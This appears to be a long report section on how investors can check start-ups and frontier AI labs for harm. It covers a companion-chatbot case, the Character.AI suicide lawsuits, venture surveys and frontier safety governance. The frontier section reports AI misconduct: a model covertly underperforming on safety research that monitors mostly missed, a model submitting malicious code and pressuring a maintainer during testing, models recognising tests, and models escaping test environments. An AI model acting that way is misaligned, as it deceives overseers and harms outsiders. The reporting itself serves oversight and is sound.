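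The CSIRO–Alphinity framework, released in April 2024, is the most detailed of these. After a first look at the industry, an investor scores a company on ten governance indicators, such as whether the board is accountable for AI. The last part has 42 questions on eight ethical principles and ends in a rating of unacceptable, weak, moderate or strong. The team interviewed 28 companies in eight sectors. Another 34% of those it invited declined, some because they used little AI and others because the subject was commercially sensitive. The companies interviewed worried mostly about privacy and cybersecurity. None raised human rights, which shows the danger of letting companies choose the topics, but the researchers covered it anyway. The framework suits large companies better than start-ups, since a team of ten will score badly on governance whatever its product.

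| Tool | Who questions whom | Main contribution to the check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty toolkit | Venture fund, start-up | Questions by sector and stage | First version, December 2025 |
| VentureESG | Network that trains funds | Training and shared methods | Now called Reframe Venture |
| Responsible Innovation Labs commitments | Funds and start-ups pledge | Forecasting and testing in general terms | Voluntary pledge from 2023 |
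| UN B-Tech investor tool | Institutional investor, technology company | Questions by topic and a way to rate answers | Published 2023, wider guidance under revision |
| PRI questionnaire | Limited partner, venture fund | Questions on the fund's own methods | Separate from PRI's private equity questionnaire |
| CSIRO–Alphinity framework | Investor, mostly larger companies | 42 questions and a four-level rating | Public since April 2024 |

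### A companion chatbot with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A start-up runs a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. The chatbot has one million users, 30% of them aged 13 to 17, and the company forecasts 20 million in three years. A fund is considering paying $8 million for 16% of the shares. It thinks the company has a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so the stake is worth $16 million on average.

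The chatbot breaks none of the fund's exclusions. The deal team lists the people it could harm, who are teenage users, their parents, and classmates whom users might imitate or discuss. The worst harm would be the chatbot encouraging a child's suicide, which is as grave as harm gets and irreversible. If 2% of teenage users mention suicidal thoughts in a year, 6,000 children would do so at the current size and 120,000 at the forecast size.

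An outside psychologist writes 50 conversations in the voice of a troubled teenager. In 30 of them the chatbot never mentions a helpline, and in four of those it encourages the idea. If 8% of real conversations went the same way, 480 children a year would get such a reply now, and 9,600 would at the forecast size. The test is small, so the true rate for conversations like these could be between about 2% and 19%, and real conversations may be less difficult. Even 2% would mean more than 100 children a year now.

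The founders could build a separate version for teenagers, without romantic role play and with staff who respond to signs of crisis. They expect this to reduce the value of a successful company by 15%, to $850 million, which would make the fund's stake worth $13.6 million. Without the changes, the fund sees a 10% chance that lawsuits or regulators will halve the value of a successful company, so the stake is worth $15.2 million. If the fund counts only harms to its returns, it would not ask for the changes unless it thought the chance of that loss was above 30%. A fund that counts all serious harms would insist on the changes before closing, and could ask for about 19% of the shares to make up for the lower value.

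The psychologist tests the new version with 300 conversations and finds no encouraging replies. The true rate is probably below 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 60 children a year now and 1,200 at the forecast size. The fund invests on the condition that the company repeats the test whenever it changes its AI model or doubles its number of teenage users. Any report of a death or serious injury prompts an immediate review. If the founders had refused to make the changes, the fund would have declined.

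### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional or real characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021. In March 2023 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment that valued it at $1 billion, although it had no revenue.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the service the following month and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), Garcia said the company had few if any ways to protect her son or alert an adult, and that its chatbots posed as friends, romantic partners and even a psychotherapist. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas brought similar suits.

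Google became a defendant because of its ties to the founders. In August 2024 it agreed to pay for a licence to Character.AI's technology and hired both founders back, in a deal that *The Wall Street Journal* put at $2.7 billion. Google said the two companies were separate and it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including those against Google.

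In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle lawsuits over teen suicides (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The settlements cover Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court filings do not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*), and no court has decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026.

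A check in March 2023 could have found several warning signs:

- The company's terms admitted Americans from the age of 13, so teenagers belonged on the list of people affected.
- In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ordered a rival companion chatbot, Replika, to stop processing Italians' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and the lack of age checks.
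- Character.AI reported that active users spent more than two hours a day on the service. An investor would normally count that as a strength, but it is also a reason to find out who those users were and what they were talking about.
- *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month that Google had declined to release the founders' earlier chatbot, partly over safety standards. An investor could have asked the founders what those objections were and whether the new product met them.

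A tester could also have signed up as a 14-year-old and described a crisis. Nobody knows what the chatbot would have replied, and the lawsuits concern later conversations. There was also little precedent, as the first widely reported case of a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, that of a Belgian man, appeared in the press days after Character.AI announced its funding. The check would not have predicted Setzer's death, but it should have identified harm to vulnerable teenagers as severe and called for protections that the company introduced years later.

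It is not publicly known whether Andreessen Horowitz looked into any of this. Press reports said the Google deal bought out investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, which would give Andreessen Horowitz and others from the 2023 round roughly two and a half times their money in 17 months. The deal came less than three months before Garcia filed her lawsuit.

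## How many investors make this check, and why others do not

Very few of the largest venture firms publish any sign that they check start-ups for harm to society. Many more say in surveys that they consider something similar, but the questions are usually vague enough that a firm can say yes without asking whom a product might hurt.

### What the largest firms publish

Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) is the widest review of large firms. It covered the 50 venture firms that had raised the most money over the previous five years, $164 billion in total, and three accelerators, which run short training programmes for groups of very young companies. Amnesty's researchers read the firms' websites, wrote to each firm's chief lawyer to ask how the firm checked for human rights risks, and compared what they learned with the UN Guiding Principles.

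Amnesty's researchers found no evidence of a human rights due diligence policy at 44 of the 53 investors. Eight others had an ESG policy or were writing one, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it met the UN standard. Only Atomico, a London firm, had a policy that potentially met it. Atomico screens companies, hires outside experts when it needs them, and says its committee turns down a deal if the company can't reduce serious risks in a reasonable time. It told Amnesty it had refused some investments because of such risks.

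Amnesty counts every firm that gave no evidence as failing. This has some basis in the Guiding Principles, under which companies should communicate how they deal with harm, but a firm that gave no evidence may still ask founders hard questions. Only six firms answered the letters, and a firm's lawyer has little to gain from replying to a campaign group. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC) lists responses to the report from three more firms, Index Ventures, Third Rock Ventures and Sofinnova Partners.

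A published policy can also overstate what a firm does. The accelerator 500 Startups wrote in its 2020 report that it took account of how companies handle data privacy, but Amnesty's researchers found no question about privacy in its screening questionnaire. Judging by documents, between one and nine of the 53 had a process that might pass, but the number that followed one could be higher or lower.

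Two years later, Amnesty International & BHRRC's *Silicon Shadows* examined the ten largest venture funds and two largest accelerators among the most active investors in generative AI. Three of the twelve mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology, and one said it did due diligence on human rights. Nine of the twelve had been in Amnesty's first study, so this is closer to a second look at the same firms than to new evidence. It does suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT changed little about what they were willing to say publicly.

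### What investors say about themselves

Anonymous surveys avoid the problem of silent lawyers. In 2019 the European Investment Fund (EIF), an EU body that invests in venture funds, ran one and received replies from 538 firms, about a quarter of those it asked. *ESG considerations in Venture Capital and Business Angel investment decisions* (Botsari and Lang, 2020) reports that 73% of the 774 respondents made ESG part of their investment decisions and 51% worked at a firm with an ESG policy. Only 8% ranked ESG among their top three criteria for choosing a company.

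The 73% is far above anything Amnesty found, partly because the EIF surveyed European firms, many of them small, and promised anonymity. The bigger reason is probably that the EIF asked about ESG, which covers carbon emissions, the treatment of staff, bribery and the make-up of the board. An investor who refuses to fund arms makers and asks about women in management can truthfully answer yes. The most common way of using ESG was to filter out companies that failed some criterion, which resembles the first step of a harm check but can be done without the other steps.

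Later EIF surveys do not show that ESG has moved up the list. In EIF's *Skills in European entrepreneurial finance* (2024), about 6% of the 471 venture managers surveyed put ESG among their top three criteria, while 67% included the management team. Knowledge of sustainability was the most common gap in their teams.

In June 2026 the EIF asked 336 venture managers and 202 private equity managers to rank six concerns about AI as an investment. The top concern for nearly half was that a few global winners would take most of the returns (EIF, 2026). The other five were dependence on American infrastructure, Europe's difficulty in capturing the value it creates, weak sales, scarce talent and unclear rules. Harm to users was not on the list. Respondents could also write comments, and the recurring themes that the EIF reports from these were capital, energy, regulation, exits, prices and staff.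 The American questionnaire of 2015–16 also left out harm.

A survey by Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute asked 56 investors directly about responsible AI. *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an ImpactAlpha article by the survey's research lead, reports that only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house, though 74% felt confident about ESG in general. Some 84% were concerned that AI could disempower the people who use it.

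These respondents were self-selected. Project Liberty Institute says the survey went out through the Reframe Venture and ImpactVC communities. ImpactVC alone has more than 700 members, so fewer than one in ten replied. In December 2025 Reframe Venture had 50 responses, hoped for 100 "in the next weeks", and planned to publish in January. The results came out in March with 56 responses. People who join a responsible-investment network and answer its questionnaire care more about the subject than most of their colleagues, so the 14% is probably too high for the industry, unless committed investors also rate themselves more harshly.

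### Whether anyone can tell at the seed stage

A seed company may have no product to test, or may later replace the one it has. Slack's founders were building an online game, and YouTube's founders first tried video dating. A harm check on either company at that stage would have examined the wrong product. The EIF's 2019 figures are consistent with this objection. Among seed investors, 66% considered ESG, compared with 80% of investors in growing companies, and Botsari and Lang suggest that older companies have more information to give. Firms managing more money were also more likely to consider ESG, with 86% doing so among those managing €500 million or more, compared with 54% among those managing less than €10 million.

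Investors estimate the size of a product's market even when they are uncertain about the product. A partner who can guess how many homes will buy a camera can also guess that some of those homes will have visitors who don't want to be filmed. PRI advises funds to fit their ESG expectations to a company's stage of growth, which in practice means a few questions at the seed round and proper tests later.

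Checking at the seed stage still takes effort, and most of it will go to products that hardly anyone ever uses, because most seed companies fail. But a seed investor who waits may find that the design is settled and that newer investors with more money now set the terms. A quick early screen seems worth the effort, though it will miss some things.

### Ratings that disagree

Experts disagree even about large companies with long public records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six ESG agencies. The average correlation between pairs of agencies was 0.54, where 1 would mean that their ratings moved perfectly together, and the pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's had a correlation of 0.92. If professionals disagree this much with annual reports in front of them, deal teams assessing a company with ten people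 and a prototype will probably disagree more, and a partner who wants the deal can choose a method that gives it a good score.

Berg and his colleagues also found that 56% of the disagreement came from differences in measurement, as when one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Differences in what the agencies chose to cover caused 38%, and differences in weighting only 6%.

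A committee can avoid much of this by not producing a score. Two testers who send a chatbot the same 50 messages should mostly agree on how often it fails to mention a helpline. They would agree much less on whether the chatbot is bad for friendship or democracy, and the objection still applies there. Such questions belong in the committee's discussion, and a score for them would mean little.

Investors accept noisy judgments when money is at stake. The partners Kerr and his colleagues studied could barely predict returns, but nobody proposed that their firm stop assessing companies.

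### Founders who can go elsewhere

The most practical objection is that founders with several offers can choose the investor who asks the fewest questions. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, about four in ten term sheets did not lead to a deal, many of them presumably because the founder preferred another investor. If a harm check drives a founder away, the company ends up with an investor who never raised the subject.

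FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, is an extreme example of competition among investors. It raised about $1.8 billion from backers including Sequoia, the Singapore state investor Temasek and a Canadian teachers' pension fund. In October 2021 it took $420.69 million from 69 investors, numbers chosen as a joke. According to a profile Sequoia published, the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was playing a video game during the call in which he won over the firm's partners. None of the investors had a seat on FTX's board.

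FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, much of which had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. John Ray, the insolvency specialist who took over, told the court that many companies in the group had never held a board meeting and that FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts. Sequoia wrote off about $214 million. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

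FTX's investors were deceived, and some had investigated at length. Temasek said it spent about eight months on due diligence and reviewed audited accounts, and it still lost $275 million. But investors could see, without detecting the fraud, that a company worth billions had no meaningful independent board. Asking for one protects their own money, and they gave up that protection to get into the deal. Since partners will drop even checks that serve only themselves, a missing harm check is poor evidence that they don't care about victims. For the same reason, proving that a harm is financially costly won't be enough to make investors look for it when others are bidding.

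Most term sheets include a binding clause that stops the founder from negotiating with other investors for a month or two. This helps a little, because a fund can test the product in that time without losing the company to a rival. If the fund then withdraws, other founders will hear about it, so it has to tell the founder at the start that the test could end the deal.

Funds could also agree to ask the same questions, which is part of the appeal of the shared frameworks described in the last section. Founders would then gain nothing by switching funds. But if even one large fund stays out, founders can go there instead, and some of the largest funds object to the check itself.

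### The argument that caution kills

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that preventable deaths caused by holding it back are "a form of murder". 404 Media quotes the passage and his list of enemy ideas, which includes ESG, tech ethics and risk management.

The argument against the check is a good one. People injured by a bad product can be counted and may sue, while people who die because a good product arrived late never know that was the reason. Suppose a start-up's diagnostic software would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 5% chance of a flaw that would kill 500 people before anyone noticed. A check that always catches the flaw would save 25 lives on average, but if it delayed the launch by three weeks, about 58 people would die waiting. On these invented numbers, the investor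 should skip the check unless the chance of the flaw is above roughly 12%.

Andreessen's reasoning about lives lost to delay depends on the length of the delay, and an investor's check need not cause one. A two-day test fits easily into the weeks that a deal takes. The reasoning also depends on the product, since few people will die if a gambling app or a companion chatbot arrives a month late. Weighing the lives lost to delay against the harm from a flaw also requires an estimate of how likely the flaw is and how many people it would hurt. Someone who accepts Andreessen's reasoning therefore still needs the harm check to find out which products it applies to.

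Critics at the time mostly attacked the list of enemies in Andreessen's manifesto. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, argued that managing risk and thinking about ethics need not block progress. Axios (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, objected that Andreessen went too far near the end of an essay that mostly set out his faith in technology.

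The firm has not backed away from the essay. On January 1, 2026, it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation in which the two founders discuss it. The firm's policy platform, set out in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) and updated in October 2025, calls bad government policy the number one threat to start-ups.

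The two men have each put $25 million behind this by donating to Leading the Future, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections so long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In Gage's summary, the network believes that regulation entrenches large companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states' AI laws. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

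So far they have had a poor return. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Most of the money that crypto and AI super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

A fund that helps defeat a law reduces the financial risk of the products the law would have covered, which also reduces the commercial reason to check them.

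An investor can oppose regulation and still check its own investments. If it thinks officials are too slow and clumsy to judge new technology, it should, if anything, see more need to judge for itself. It isn't known how much the partners at Andreessen Horowitz do this. In 2021, Amnesty International found no evidence of human rights checks at eight of the ten largest firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) lists 18 of the firm's investments that Johnston considers harmful, including companion apps and a site hosting thousands of models for making deepfakes, most of them of identifiable women. Johnston picked the most notorious cases from a very large portfolio, so the list can't show that the firm chooses worse than its rivals, but it does show that whatever checks the firm made didn't keep these companies out.

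### What the law required in 2026

European fund managers, including venture firms, have had to publish information on sustainability since March 2021 under the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation. This includes a statement on the damage their investments do to other people and the environment, but a firm with fewer than 500 employees, which covers practically every venture firm, may instead state that it doesn't consider such damage and explain why. The mandatory indicators for firms that do report include carbon emissions, the gender pay gap and controversial weapons, but none directly covers injuries to a product's users. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the firm-level statement. The change would apply only 18 months after the new law takes effect, so the old rules still applied in 2026.

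The EU's 2024 due diligence directive came closer to making the UN process compulsory, but it never covered venture capital. The original text exempted investment funds and did not require banks to examine the businesses they lend to. In early 2026 the EU narrowed it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and postponed its application to July 2029. Venture firms are far too small to be covered, though a very large company may still question the start-ups that supply it.

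Few investors were motivated by fear of regulators. In the EIF's 2019 survey, only about one in ten venture managers gave regulation or similar initiatives as a reason for considering ESG, while 75% gave ethics. In the 2025–26 survey, investors complained more about not knowing what the AI rules would require than about the cost of complying with them.

No US federal rule requires a venture firm to look for harm to outsiders, and the government has been moving away from ESG. The Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its own climate disclosure rule in court in March 2025. Two months later the Labor Department said it would replace a 2022 rule on how managers of private pension plans may consider ESG factors.

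Investors have changed their vocabulary faster than their work. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) describes a big European fundraising conference in June where "resilience, sovereignty, and returns" replaced talk of sustainability, even as British and continental funds were close to agreeing common standards for ESG reports. In the US, according to ImpactAlpha, limited partners now ask funds directly about AI risk without using the term ESG.

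Some state laws restrict the reasons investors may act on, not just the words they use. Since 2023, Florida has required managers of its public pension money to base decisions only on factors they expect to affect risk or return. A manager bound by that rule could refuse to invest in a companion chatbot company because lawsuits might ruin it, but not because children might die after the fund had sold its shares.

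## How to check the safety of a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, give investors far more to read than start-ups do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety policies and long reports on their models. Outside organisations test those models, and others grade the companies. But most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and little of it shows whether they would hold back a finished model that customers were waiting to buy.

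### The safety framework

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

An investor should look first at the thresholds, the levels of AI ability that call for stronger protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. One year would then bring as much progress as two years used to, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it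 would grow 81-fold.

Applying that definition requires a judgment about how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic makes that judgment first, and others may disagree. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. In the same week of November, Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An investor who had read only the policy would have missed both METR's conclusion and Anthropic's warning.

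Safety frameworks also change. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it split the policy into plans it expects to carry out regardless of its rivals and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argued that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but the change made the promise most useful to an outsider depend on what competitors do. Anthropic issued four more versions by July, each with a marked-up comparison, and an investor will learn more from these comparisons than from the latest text.

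Companies also grade their own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of finding more ways around its filters against biological weapons than outsiders had found through its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. The result may well be sound, but Anthropic set the goal, built the testing system and ran the comparison, so for now it is the company's own claim.

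### Model reports, outside tests and incidents

With each major model, developers usually publish a report, often called a system card or model card, that describes their tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Some reports arrive late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model card weeks later.

Even a safety report published on time can go out of date quickly. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without telling the staff who assigned it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it described it as improving AI's abilities. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this, and the company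 did not find the exact cause. People were already using the model by then, so an investor who had read only its launch documents would have missed the problem.

The finding also weakens other evidence, because developers use their own models in safety research. If a model does poor work and no one notices, the company's conclusions could be wrong even though no one intended to mislead. Yet OpenAI found the gap only because it ran the comparison, and it then published the result. A careless investor would rate a rival that never ran such a comparison as safer, because the rival would have no gap to report.

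Outside testing gives the company less control over the evidence, but the results can be hard to interpret. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its account in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and found that no harm had resulted. The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so ordinary customers would have used a more restricted model.

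The institute then replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test, and they might behave differently when they don't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

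CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that, over one summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Counting such incidents is a bad way to compare companies, since companies that look harder find more. It is better to ask who discovered each incident, how long the company took to disclose it, and what the company changed afterwards. An investor could also ask the company about incidents that caused no harm and never became public.

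### Departures and ratings

People who leave a safety team know things that outsiders don't, and some give up a lot of money to go. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports on safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who quit within a week of each other in February and publicly warned about the risks. But a resignation reflects one person's judgment, and the reason for it may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

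Former employees' silence is hard to interpret because they may have agreed not to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign such agreements, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. An investor can ask for the company's exit agreements and for the number of people who left its safety teams and its other research teams in the past year.

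Ratings are meant to combine all this. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company letter grades from A to F, which the institute averaged.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
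| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

Anthropic came first overall, but the experts gave it a D+ for its preparations against the most extreme risks. Its best grade was for sharing information. Each area counts equally towards the overall grade, so a company can make up for weak plans against extreme risks by publishing a lot. An investor worried about a catastrophe should look at the grades for each area.

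A company's grade also depends partly on whether it cooperates with the institute and shares its views. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be careful and still disagree with that statement. Elon Musk's company xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, and readers can't tell from the grade alone how much of the fall was due to the missing survey rather than the company's conduct.

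The index relies mainly on public information, and the institute acknowledges that it can't check the companies' claims. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the Mythos 5 incident and OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. Investors reading the index in December would also need to review the six months of news since then.

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify, measure, treat and govern risk. A company with a well-written framework can score well without following it. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when it graded frameworks, although its own experts did the scoring. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

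### Who can stop a release

A more direct check is to ask what would happen if a company's safety staff wanted to delay a profitable model. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a three-part test. Somebody must have the authority to pause a release, the company must have the money to sustain the delay, and managers who bypass the rule must face consequences. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, wants the company to specify in advance what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes, and who may override it. Anyone who overrides it should record the reasons before the release.

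Anthropic is fairly clear about who decides. Before each release, a team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must also approve. Since April 2026 the Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

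The weakness is that one of the two people who normally decide is the chief executive, who answers for revenue. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks because its safeguards against misuse weren't good enough. He said the delay could last longer if he was dissatisfied in January. This is good evidence that he will sometimes accept a costly delay, but it doesn't show whether the safety staff could impose one he opposed, which is the harder case in Sharma's test.

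The delay was also contrary to some expectations. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The delay is only six weeks, though, and Amodei still wants the government to impose longer delays on the whole industry.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of new models and makes recommendations, but company leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end this power and assess the risks of using a model inside the company before staff use it widely, instead of afterwards. Since September 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns. This is a formal check on the chief executive, but it is unclear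 whether the committee has ever delayed a release against management's wishes.

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to assess, because the institute couldn't establish which internal body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. The February 2025 version of DeepMind's framework gives three Google councils as examples of bodies that might approve the response to a dangerous ability, but doesn't specify which of them decides. An investor in Alphabet, Google's parent company, could reasonably ask which one does.

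Governments can also force a delay. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models over national security concerns, and that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. So even an investor who cares only about returns has a reason to ask whether the company could afford a pause.

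### What a 90-day delay would cost

Sharma suggests that the finance chief should model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Anthropic's filings contain enough figures for a rough version, which would be an illustration and not a forecast.

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from $11.6 billion in the second. Another quarter of growth at that rate would add about $8 billion. If delaying a model for 90 days wiped out all of that growth, Anthropic would forgo about $8 billion in revenue.

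The company could afford that. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The forgone revenue is about 5% of this. Costs might keep rising, because the company would already have ordered its computing. If operating expenses also grew by 47%, from $17.5 billion to almost $26 billion, the company would have an operating loss of about $9 billion for the quarter, or 6% of the available money.

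The cost would be much higher if the delay set Anthropic back permanently. In the table, growth resumes at 47% after the delay, but each quarter's revenue arrives one quarter late.

| Quarter | Revenue without delay | Revenue with delay | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $24.9bn | $17.0bn | $7.9bn |
| Second | $36.5bn | $24.9bn | $11.6bn |
| Third | $53.6bn | $36.5bn | $17.1bn |

The total is about $37 billion in nine months, a quarter of the money available. This probably overstates the loss, because growth had already slowed from 144% to 47% in one quarter and customers would keep buying the existing models during a delay. But the estimate could be too low if a rival released a better model in those 90 days and Anthropic's customers moved to it.

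Anthropic's spending commitments of about $895 billion are a bigger constraint than its cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. The commitments are six times the money available, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing. The $70.7 billion due within a year comes to nearly $18 billion a quarter, more than the company's third-quarter revenue. The $8 billion is less than 1% of the commitments, so one 90-day delay looks affordable, but a delay of that length with every new model might not be.

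An investor in OpenAI would have to ask the company for equivalent figures. Google DeepMind is under the least financial pressure, since its parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of more than $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A shortage of cash is therefore unlikely to make DeepMind release a model too early.

### What happens to managers who bypass the rule

Sharma wants any bypass reported promptly to a board committee, with a plan to correct it and clear consequences for whoever was responsible. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches of its safety framework and protects them from retaliation. Sharma would still ask who makes sure the company has the required approvals before it proceeds. Managers also have less need to break a rule if the company can rewrite it, and Anthropic has rewritten its framework five times in 2026.

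California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about 1/8,000 of the forgone revenue in the 90-day example.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 partly, by one director's account, over the unreviewed GPT-4 test in India. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board, so the consequences fell mainly on the people who had tried to enforce the rule. Those directors had other complaints about Altman and explained themselves badly, so a later OpenAI board might still be able to discipline a chief executive, but it would surely remember what happened in 2023.

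### What an investor can learn in confidence

METR's review of Anthropic is the best public evidence of what confidential access adds. METR read a private version of the company's risk report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing information. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but questioned one judgment about a threshold, which would have been hard to do from the public report alone.

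Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, "employee-like access" inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation requiring frontier developers to have such embedded evaluators. They could find out whether staff had asked for a delay and been overruled, which a tester with access only to the model could not.

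There is much less evidence about what investors see. Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI presumably gave it more information than an ordinary shareholder would get, but it isn't publicly known whether any investor in Anthropic has read the private risk report.

A large investor negotiating a private deal could ask to read the unredacted report, speak to the outside evaluators without managers present, and see a list of every release that safety staff had tried to delay, with the outcome of each. Getting this access is harder once a company's shares trade publicly. Under US rules, a listed company generally can't give important information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential, and a shareholder who learns in confidence that a major model is unsafe can't legally sell before the public finds out.

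## How to write safety conditions into an investment contract

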